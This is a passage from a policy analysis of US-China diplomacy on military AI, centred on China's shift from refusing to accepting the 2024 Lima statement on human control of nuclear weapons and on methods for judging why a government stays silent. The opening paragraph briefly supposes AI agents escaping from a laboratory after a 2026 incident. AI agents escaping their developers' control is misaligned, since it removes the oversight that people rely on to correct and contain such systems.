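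Chinese policy can also change for other reasons. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that it has swung between control and growth as leaders have changed their view of China's technological and economic position. On their account, Beijing might tighten its rules once it feels it has caught up, even if nothing new has gone wrong. The attack of July 2026 happened while China was still behind, and it led to warnings and guidance but no new binding limit on training. It was also an American accident, which Chinese commentators could blame on American policy. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing would have to decide whether its own companies needed more than advice.

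## Human control of nuclear weapons: a refusal later reversed

Between early 2023 and September 2024, China passed up several chances to join the United States in affirming that humans should control nuclear weapons, but it did so on 16 November 2024. Because China changed its answer, analysts can compare each explanation for the earlier refusals with what happened next. They also have several accounts from Jake Sullivan, who took part as Biden's national security adviser.

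### The pledge and the missing clause

In a single sentence, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment that August, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In the Pentagon's usage, a weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person has selected and authorised the target, while a weapon with a human "on the loop" can act without permission, though a person can stop it.

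China's failure to match the US pledge in 2022 means very little. The pledge described American forces, did not mention AI and contained no request to Beijing. Washington also gave up nothing it wanted, since no president would wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The first real request came on 16 February 2023, twelve days after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon. At a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the State Department launched a political declaration for other countries to endorse. One of its guidelines, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, was that states should keep human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions. China did not endorse the declaration, but it did endorse the summit's own "call to action", a modest text with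 no legal commitments. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) puts the number of other countries that endorsed it at about 60, while RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, puts the total at more than 50.

By November 2023 the United States had removed the nuclear clause. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the United Nations that many countries had welcomed the clause, but that the subject "requires much more discussion" and that Washington did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block". She did not name the countries that had hesitated.

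China still stayed out, so the clause cannot have been its only objection. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the final text with a commentary. The text contains ten non-binding measures, such as testing military AI thoroughly and training the people who use it. Endorsing states also promised to release information about how they were carrying out the measures and to keep discussing them with one another. Washington planned to convene the first discussion. Beijing may have disliked the transparency, or the idea of joining a group that Americans had founded. In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang reported a third explanation from analysts, who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

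### Woodside, and Deeks's explanation

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, two days after the 45 countries joined. The South China Morning Post had run a headline, based on unnamed sources, that the two presidents were set to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and did not set up formal talks on the subject, though Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi. In this report's terms this was a delay, and it looked like a refusal largely because the press had led people to expect an agreement.

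In an early explanation, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had worked on the staff of Biden's National Security Council, argued that the goal had been too ambitious because the two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI. She also pointed out that the United States had already bound itself in 2022 and so had nothing new to offer in return, which might have made the pledge less attractive to China even if Chinese officials thought it was a good idea. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because a rival made it, might have added to the problem. She noted that the removal of the clause from the political declaration showed that other countries were cautious too.

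Her reading has held up fairly well. She expected agreement to take much more talking, and it came a year later, after Sullivan and Wang had met for 12 hours in Bangkok in January 2024 and officials had met in Geneva that May. Her other two points explain less. They may have slowed China down, but it agreed at Lima even though the United States still had nothing new to concede and was still an adversary asking for the same kind of promise.

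### Three accounts of Geneva

On 24 June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation to Geneva, told a conference that the United States did not think autonomous systems should be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The Washington Times (2024) reported that, according to Chhabra, China disagreed and had rejected such limits at Geneva. This is the clearest evidence of a refusal, but the newspaper paraphrased his remarks about China, so readers cannot tell whether China rejected the principle, rejected a particular text or merely declined to commit itself.

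Other accounts differ. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours and stressed a shared desire to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. In November, Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote in the Reuters article *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the Geneva talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

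The first two accounts are compatible, because a Chinese diplomat could agree that an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster without having the authority to endorse an American formula. The Reuters account is harder to reconcile with them. Chhabra's account deserves more weight because, unlike the Reuters account, it came from someone in the room.

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). This suggests that the Chinese side both saw the risk differently and had a grievance about chips, though the account concerns AI in general more than nuclear weapons.

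Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell, speaking at the same conference as Chhabra, was more hopeful. He thought China would not discuss limits on its growing arsenal but might be willing to discuss AI in nuclear command and control. Chhabra's remarks alone gave little reason to expect what happened in November.

### The Seoul and Lima texts

China's next public chance came on 10 September 2024, at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but about 30 others that had sent government representatives, including China, did not. Fortune ran AFP's story under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

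The headline is a poor summary of the blueprint, which Digital Watch reproduces as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). The blueprint has 20 numbered paragraphs, and the nuclear clause is only part of one. A government could have declined to endorse it because of any of the other 19. One paragraph calls for measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, which a Chinese official might have read as support for export controls, although it adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. Another acknowledges the American political declaration, which China had twice declined to endorse. China did not say publicly which paragraph, if any, it objected to, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment.

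Less than ten weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The nuclear clause in the Seoul blueprint was much broader. It called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

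Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and warns a president that missiles are on their way. The Seoul clause would require a human to be involved in producing that warning, because it informs the president's decision. The Lima sentence requires only that the president make the decision, even if he has ten minutes and no information except the system's warning. Steene and Jenks describe the danger as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendation without thinking.

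Unlike the Lima sentence, the Seoul clause covers carrying out the decision as well as making it. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that, according to The Washington Times, can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A government with such a system might claim to comply with the Lima sentence because a human had decided in advance to switch it on. That argument would be much harder to make under the Seoul clause.

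The American pledge of 2022 is firmer than either text. The Pentagon wrote that the United States "will maintain" a human in the loop, while the presidents at Lima only affirmed the need for human control.

Later descriptions have made the Lima statement sound stronger than it was. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said the two countries had agreed, as a matter of policy, never to hand the decision to an AI. The Los Angeles Times described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. If China turned out to be using AI for early warning, Americans who remembered these descriptions might accuse it of breaking a promise it never made.

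The two governments published nearly the same words at the time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) included the nuclear sentence but left out another on developing military AI prudently. A spokesperson's fuller account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both, and its nuclear sentence matches the American one almost word for word. Officials must have agreed on a text. There is no comparable evidence of an agreed text for the "joint guardrails" of November 2026.

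### What changed between the refusals and Lima

| Occasion | Form | Limit on offer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | American declaration, open to other states | Human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions | No endorsement |
| November 2023, revised declaration | The same | No nuclear clause | No endorsement |
| November 2023, Woodside | Presidents' meeting | Reportedly, no autonomy in nuclear command and control | No agreement; advisers to keep talking |
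| May 2024, Geneva | Officials' meeting | No autonomous systems near a launch decision | Not accepted, by the American account |
| September 2024, Seoul | Summit document for many countries | Human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions | No endorsement |
| November 2024, Lima | Presidents' meeting | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepted |

Comparing Seoul with Lima suggests that format mattered. In Seoul, China could only endorse or decline a long document, while in Lima its president issued one sentence jointly with the American president. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two presidents also met at Woodside and reached no agreement. The result also contradicts analysts who thought China preferred multilateral discussions, since China turned down two multilateral texts and accepted a bilateral one. However, it preferred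 to work through the United Nations, which organised neither the declaration nor the REAIM summits.

Narrower wording is a more likely explanation for the reversal. If the reports before Woodside were accurate, the Americans wanted to keep autonomy out of the whole command system, and at Lima they settled for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have had a practical reason to care about the difference. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads in 2023, while the United States and Russia each had more than 1,700 deployed, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. Chinese military writers have worried that AI could help an enemy find China's missiles. A country that fears losing its smaller force in a first strike has a strong interest in fast warning, and might not want to promise how its warning systems will work. This is a guess about Chinese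 planning, but it would explain why China might refuse the broad clause and accept the narrow one.

Biden was also about to leave office. Trump had won the election 11 days earlier, and Sullivan told reporters at Lima that the incoming administration had given no assurance that it would honour the statement. Beijing may have seen the statement as a farewell gesture to Biden that required little of China, or as a way to show Trump that China was a reasonable partner. But it could instead have saved the concession for Trump, who might have offered something in return. When a reporter suggested that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement beforehand, Sullivan did not dispute it, so they probably did most of the work before the election. Biden's departure may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to be the main reason China agreed.

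Sullivan's accounts favour negotiation as the explanation for the reversal, though he was cautious at first. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked him how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, and he replied that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. When another reporter pressed him, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

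Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. He gave two reasons: China was inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so talks with Washington on the subject would "open daylight between Russia and China". A month later he told PBS that the negotiation had taken "nearly a year". On either account, the two sides were negotiating during months when outsiders saw only refusals. *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, described the depth of the talks as surprising.

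The Russian motive is not among the five explanations, and it could easily be important. But it does not explain the change by itself, because agreeing at Lima set China apart from Russia as much as signing at Seoul would have.

All of these accounts come from the American side, and Sullivan has some interest in presenting the statement as hard-won. The drafts would clarify much about why China first refused. If they showed that the Americans offered the Lima sentence at Woodside and China refused it, the wording was not the problem. Without the drafts, the most plausible explanation is that China objected to a broad limit in texts that others had written, and accepted a narrow one after about a year of private negotiation.

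### How the five explanations fare

Slow decision-making fits the sequence of events best. China agreed at a leaders' meeting, after months of talks and with no visible American concession except on the wording. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had authorised the AI talks out of conviction, but with a "level of urgency" that was "considerably lower than ours". That would be expected if Chinese agencies were considering the subject without a deadline. The lower urgency also partly reflects a different view of the risk, because officials tend to put off dealing with problems that do not worry them.

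Linkage to other disputes explains the refusal poorly. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons for Taiwan, and that dispute had worsened by the time Xi agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He also complained at Lima about American chip controls, which Biden refused to loosen. China may still have used both disputes to justify delay, but neither stopped it from agreeing.

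Doubts about American motives explain the refusal a little better. Sullivan said the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap", and by the Chinese account Xi told Biden at the same meeting that containing China was "bound to fail". Those doubts evidently persisted after the agreement, which suggests that China can accept a limit while distrusting Washington. This limit was easier to accept because, unlike a slowdown, it did not set China back in the AI race.

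The evidence on whether saving face mattered is mixed. A joint sentence meant that China did not have to sign up to an American text. The spokesperson presented the sentence as building on each country's support for the other's UN resolution, and neither resolution existed at the time of Woodside. The spokesperson also said that Xi had met Biden "upon request". Biden went to Xi's hotel for the meeting, though only because it was Xi's turn to host. These details would have made agreement more comfortable for Beijing, but nothing shows that they were necessary.

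The case helps least in judging whether China acted in bad faith. China's later statement counts against the suspicion, plausible in the summer of 2024, that it was refusing because it wanted to let AI control its missiles. But an insincere government could have made the same statement. The statement is not legally binding, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. China probably did not have to change any plan to agree, since Sullivan said at Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

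Suppose a sincere government would eventually have agreed to such a sentence with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. An analyst who initially put the probability of sincerity at 50% would then raise it to only 53% after the agreement. The reversal does show that a Chinese refusal need not be final, and that public refusals can coincide with private bargaining. An analyst who concluded in June 2024 that China would never agree was wrong, whatever Chinese leaders privately intended.

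### The summit that both countries declined to join

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, allows a comparison because this time neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. REAIM said the text was meant to move from principles towards practice, and fewer countries signed it than in Seoul. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, had warned in 2024 that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off.

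Geopolitechs summarised an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. According to Jin, the United States refused because it wanted to protect its lead, keep its options open in autonomous weapons and write the rules only with its allies, while posing as responsible. Jin said China refused because the principles were vague, the framework could entrench Western dominance and some of the provisions seemed biased.

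Jin was therefore judging the two absences by different standards, attributing selfish motives to the Americans and mostly principled ones to the Chinese. He did admit that China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop its own weapons, which is much the same motive he criticised in Washington. His account is more convincing where he treats the two governments alike. He wrote that both doubted anyone could verify such rules, feared that rivals would cheat and thought the text too general to deal with the real dangers.

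Fortune's headline about Seoul had the opposite bias. It named only China, though some 30 countries had not signed, and presented China's absence from a long document as a refusal to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. The same reasoning, applied to A Coruña, would suggest that the United States had given up the principles it endorsed in Seoul. But it still held to the nuclear one in May 2026, when the Trump administration told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control Association. Analysts had no better reason to read China's absence as a change of nuclear policy than to read the American one that way.

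### Whether the pledge still stands

Each country has restated its position since Lima, separately and in different words. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 report repeated almost all of the 2022 pledge, including the part about informing decisions, which the Lima sentence had left out.

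China's nearest equivalent is a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation at A Coruña, used similar language. These statements cover more kinds of weapon than the Lima sentence, but they are vaguer, because China can decide which systems are "relevant" and the quoted passages do not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. They are consistent with the Lima sentence but do not clearly repeat it.

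The two governments do not appear to have reaffirmed the Lima sentence together. The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 referred to human control or involvement only in general terms. A joint text repeating the sentence would have been easy to write, since both sides had already agreed on the words.

No one had built on the Lima sentence by the summer of 2026. Sullivan said that during the transition he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, and that they did not seem particularly interested. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. So the United States and China have yet to discuss a case the sentence leaves open, in which a human makes the decision but relies on a machine's warning.

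## How to tell the explanations apart

China accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima after declining a related clause in Seoul. Both the forum and the wording had changed, so nobody outside the talks can be sure which change mattered. Most non-responses give analysts even less to compare. Analysts can better distinguish the explanations by deciding in advance what they would expect to see if each were true, and a government can go further by varying its own offers and comparing China's responses.

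### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the signs an analyst would expect to see if each explanation were the main reason for a non-response. An asterisk marks a sign that fits at least one other explanation about as well.

| Explanation | Timing | Who replies | Reasons given | Action at home | Reaction to a new format, author or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | China promises when a promise buys something* | Any official, because the promise costs little* | New objections replace those that Americans meet* | Secret orders contradict public statements | Accepts vague terms but no checks* |
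| Slow decisions | Movement around leaders' meetings* | Spokespeople at first, later someone who outranks the agencies | Set phrases, then technical questions* | Agencies appoint staff and circulate drafts* | Little reaction until a leader sets a deadline |
| Face or protest | Contact stops after a quarrel and resumes as it eases | Quiet channels stay open while public ones close | A spoiled "atmosphere" or a named grievance* | Nothing distinctive* | Face: accepts the same terms in private or as a joint text. Protest: reacts only when the quarrel eases |
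| Doubt about motives | Objections follow new American restrictions* | Officials in charge of trade and security* | Containment, with the offending clause named* | China relies less on American suppliers* | Fairer terms help more than a new forum |
| Different reading of the risk | Positions shift after an accident or new research* | Scientists and regulators* | The same reasons at home and abroad | Firm rules on the dangers China ranks highest* | Accepts a different remedy, whoever proposes it |

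Most of the cells have an asterisk, so a single sign is usually not enough to infer a motive confidently. The only distinctive sign of bad faith is a secret order, which outsiders rarely see, so analysts will seldom be able to prove bad faith or rule it out.

Timing helps most when contact stops abruptly. After Washington announced an arms sale to Taiwan in October 2008, China closed the telephone line between the two defence ministries and did not reopen it until a senior Chinese general visited the United States in 2009. It closed the line again after another arms sale in January 2010. Protest can explain why China twice closed a working line after an arms sale, but slow paperwork can't.

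The last column is the most useful, because it compares two Chinese answers to similar requests.

### Whose words count

Foreign reports often attribute a remark to "Beijing" whether it came from the president or a newspaper columnist. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller ranked Chinese statements by how much authority they carry. They studied crises in which China threatened or used force, and found three parallel hierarchies.

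| Rank | Leaders | Government and foreign ministry | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial |
| 2 | Politburo member or vice-premier | Statement by the foreign ministry | Commentator article |
| 3 | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Statement by the ministry's spokesperson | Observer article |
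| 4 | Provincial Party chief or governor | Spokesperson's remark at a press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

China's warnings to Vietnam moved up the ranking during their border crisis. In July 1978 local officials protested about border incidents. A vice foreign minister took up the complaint in August, and by late October the foreign ministry was issuing strong protests in its own name. *People's Daily* moved from a commentator article in September to an editorial in November, and on 25 December it told Vietnam not to complain later that China had given no clear warning. On 17 February 1979 the Chinese government announced a counterattack in a statement of the highest rank, and its troops crossed the border.

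By this ranking, Guo Jiakun's warning about fear-mongering, which many newspapers presented as Beijing's rejection of an AI slowdown, belongs in the bottom row. Godwin and Miller wrote that at that level Beijing may simply be putting its position on record. The state security minister's article calling for faster work on AI risks belongs one row higher because of his rank. Wang Yi's call for joint rules ranks above both, and Xi's call to keep AI under human control ranks highest.

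Several widely quoted sources do not appear in the table. *Global Times* is missing because only *People's Daily* speaks for the Party's Central Committee on foreign disputes, and even its ordinary signed articles and interviews do not count. Xinhua's commentary counts only when the agency says it is authorised. *Qiushi* is also missing, which is another reason to be cautious about its November warning on human survival. Experts at a forum have no rank, however well connected.

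Leaders' statements are also somewhat less reliable when they reach readers through foreign sources. Godwin and Miller advise caution about statements that appear only in foreign media, because Chinese officials have not checked the wording or the translation. An American official's summary of what Xi said in private, such as Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, warrants even more caution.

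The ranking shows how far Beijing has committed itself, but not why. A low-ranking reply could come from a ministry that lacks instructions, or from a government that regards the proposal as beneath it. Godwin and Miller studied threats over territory, and their cases end in 2004. Beijing might handle AI more informally, so the absence of a high-ranking statement is weak evidence that it doesn't care.

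### An update with five explanations

The earlier calculation about silence compared bad faith with everything else. The same arithmetic works for all five explanations if the analyst treats each as a candidate for the main reason. Suppose that, before seeing new evidence, an analyst gives each a prior probability of 20%, and that China then accepts in a meeting between leaders what it had declined in a multilateral text.

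The analyst next estimates how likely that would be under each explanation. The numbers here are invented, but there is a reason for each:

- Face or protest gets 0.6, because a joint announcement spares China from signing up to somebody else's document.
- Slow decisions gets 0.3. A summit can force the agencies to finish, though they may need longer.
- Doubt about motives also gets 0.3, since a new forum does little to change who benefits.
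- Bad faith gets 0.2, on the assumption that an insincere government would rather avoid commitments.
- A different reading of the risk gets 0.1, because the danger is the same in either forum.

Multiplying each likelihood by 20% gives products that add up to 30%. The face or protest explanation contributes 12 of those 30 percentage points, so its posterior probability (its probability given the evidence) is 40%.

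| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the first likelihood is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | 20% | 0.2 | 13% | 28% |
| Slow decisions | 20% | 0.3 | 20% | 17% |
| Face or protest | 20% | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
| Doubt about motives | 20% | 0.3 | 20% | 17% |
| Different reading of the risk | 20% | 0.1 | 7% | 6% |

The last column shows how sensitive the result is to the analyst's opinion of what an insincere government would do. If the commitment is vague and nobody can check it, such a government could agree without changing its behavior, and might well do so for the publicity. Raising the likelihood under bad faith from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the posterior probability of bad faith from 13% to 28%, without any new evidence about China.

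This is also not quite what happened in 2024, because the Lima sentence was narrower than the Seoul clause. A government that distrusted Washington or disagreed about the danger would be more likely to accept narrower terms. If the analyst keeps bad faith at 0.5 and raises those two likelihoods to 0.5 and 0.4, every posterior falls between 13% and 26%. The analyst has learned very little, because two features of the offer changed at once.

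### Heuer's method

Few analysts want to put a number on every hunch. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed a procedure that asks for less arithmetic. Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, set out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently. For a Chinese non-response, the list should include the possibility that nobody in Beijing received a clear request.
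2. List the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should have happened but did not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and ask how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and reword or merge hypotheses that no evidence can separate.
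5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the strongest.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if one of them were wrong or if the other side had planted it.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say in advance what future events would change the conclusion.

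The third step matters most. Heuer compared weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The likelihood ratio for such evidence is close to 1. In his worked example, on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he planned. A Chinese set phrase usually deserves no weight for the same reason.

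He also distinguished hypotheses that analysts have disproved from those they have not proved. In 1998 American intelligence saw no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and India tested them. A government hiding its preparations would also have shown no sign. Similarly, a lack of evidence of Chinese bad faith counts against it only if analysts could expect to see such evidence.

The procedure seems sensible, but experiments provide little evidence that it improves judgment. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested 50 British intelligence analysts. Half trained in the method and used it, while the others worked as they liked. All read about a detained man and judged how likely he was to belong to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so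 the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

The trained group missed the right probabilities by 26 percentage points on average and the control group by 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guesses missed by 33. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 177% on average in the trained group and 154% in the control group.

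Heuer's method did help with one part of the task. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which characteristics were useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and the true values, against 0.17 in the control group. But they failed to turn this into better probabilities. One reason may be that the method, as usually taught, counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. It also ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Dhami (2019) pointed out that it therefore departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculations above, when the starting probabilities are far from equal, as they were in this task, where one tribe made up 5% of the population and another 45%.

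However, the experiment partly compared two groups that were doing much the same thing. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80% of the control group drew up a matrix unprompted, and that most of the trained group ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis.

Dhami and colleagues also tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. Putting hypotheses in rows reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for a preferred answer, but putting them in columns, as Heuer advised, did not. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias in the first place. Both studies used short puzzles with two hypotheses and ready-made evidence, so we can learn little from them about an analyst who has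 spent a career distrusting China.

Simple corrections to the analysts' answers worked better than the method. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, so that 20, 30, 40 and 30% would become 15, 25, 35 and 25%. They then averaged the answers of all 50 analysts. Together, the two corrections cut the error by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. But averaging random guesses reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers rather than from combining the analysts' knowledge.

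An office that studies China could use Heuer's matrix to find the few pieces of evidence that distinguish the explanations, then average three people's separate estimates of how likely each explanation is. Averaging won't remove an error that all three share, so at least one of them should start from a different view of Beijing.

### Changing one feature at a time

Analysts have to wait for evidence, but a government can create some by repeating an offer with one feature changed. If China's response also changes, that feature was probably the obstacle.

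The simplest change is to ask privately, which is also the test suggested earlier for the face explanation. Washington could propose the nuclear clause from Seoul word for word. If China accepted it privately, concern about face would seem a more likely explanation, but so would the reluctance to break openly with Russia that Sullivan mentioned.

Washington could also let another country propose the same text. A warmer response from Beijing would suggest that it had discounted the idea because it came from the United States. The other country would need to want the limit for its own reasons, because Beijing would have more reason for suspicion than before if it discovered that the country was merely fronting for an American draft.

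A third test is to remove a disputed term, such as the Seoul paragraph on "irresponsible actors". If China then signs, the objection was real and limited. If China raises a new objection, the old one looks more like an excuse, although both could be sincere.

Finally, the two sides could agree on a date for China's answer that isn't close to any summit. A slow government that had begun work should be able to meet it, or at least explain what it still needs. If several such dates passed without either, slowness alone would be an unconvincing explanation. A deadline set by the US without Chinese agreement would be a poor test, because it would look like an ultimatum and China might stay silent to save face.

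Diplomacy limits how clean such tests can be. An offer with four features that Washington can each change or leave alone has 16 versions, and Washington will get to try only a few. Chinese officials' memory of one attempt will also affect their response to the next, and a new quarrel may have started in the meantime. It makes sense to begin with the private request, which is easy to make and which Beijing can refuse without embarrassment.

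A government should also test the other side only with offers it would be content to see accepted. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) examines the 1955 talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May. The talks still failed, and declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. An observer who looked only at the American proposals would have misjudged which side was reluctant.

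### Osgood's steps and Kennedy's pause

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought a series of small unilateral steps could build trust as well as test it. He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and described it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the adversary to reciprocate. The step should be small enough to reverse without endangering the country, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary reciprocates, the next step is bigger.

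Osgood's GRIT strategy differs from tit-for-tat in how it treats silence. Two tit-for-tat players caught in a feud will keep retaliating, whereas Osgood wanted a government to keep taking small steps for a while even without an answer, because a suspicious adversary may dismiss the first one as a trick. Repeated steps also give analysts several observations, though silences that share a cause provide little more evidence than a single silence.

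Osgood's supporters most often cite the case of President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the pause worked. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and in his account the pause led directly to the treaty. Both countries also cut their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their front-line troops in Central Europe. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni had examined some of these steps in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), which treated the period as a test of psychological theory.

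The pause looks less decisive because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already made several decisions that it cannot have caused. He had dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962, and the Arms Control Association notes that he then accepted an American and British proposal of April 1963 to send senior experts. An editorial note to Kennedy's *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* records that on 30 April he also accepted a visit by a personal representative of the president. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, Kennedy said in the speech announcing the pause that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow.

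Kennedy's pledge not to test in the atmosphere also required no immediate change by either country, because neither had tested there since December 1962. The Soviet Union reciprocated by continuing not to test.

The speech may still have affected what the talks produced. They had stalled over the number of inspections, with Moscow offering two or three a year and Washington wanting more. In August 1962 the Soviet Union rejected a Western offer of a treaty that needed no inspections because it left out underground tests. In July 1963, three weeks after the speech, Khrushchev said he would sign such a treaty. By then, the two countries had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with Beijing, a split that the treaty deepened, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Kennedy's speech probably made agreement easier, but the evidence does not show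 that it was the main cause.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 shows how a pause can go wrong. In March that year, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research centre CNA, describes how the countries rushed through many tests in the seven months before the moratorium began. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Negotiators did not produce a treaty in that time, partly because they were unsure whether anyone could verify one. AI developers who expected a pause would have a similar reason to rush a training run beforehand.

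Like Osgood's steps, Anthropic's six-week delay was small and easy to reverse. But it came from a company that announced no sequence of further steps and did not specifically invite Beijing to reciprocate. China's failure to answer it is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to GRIT. In a fairer test, the US government would announce, for example, that it will share details of one serious AI accident each quarter, and would invite China to do the same.

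### Three objections

Some political scientists think the exercise is hopeless. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014–15), by Sebastian Rosato, argues that a great power can almost never be confident that a rival means well. Only a few leaders know a country's intentions, and they have good reasons to hide them. Outsiders look instead at ideology, weapons or membership of international bodies, but aggressive and peaceful governments can look alike on all of these. Even a correct reading would soon go out of date, because leaders and their plans change. The Chinese record supports much of this, since public statements have proved weak evidence and the 2015 cyber agreement held only for a while.

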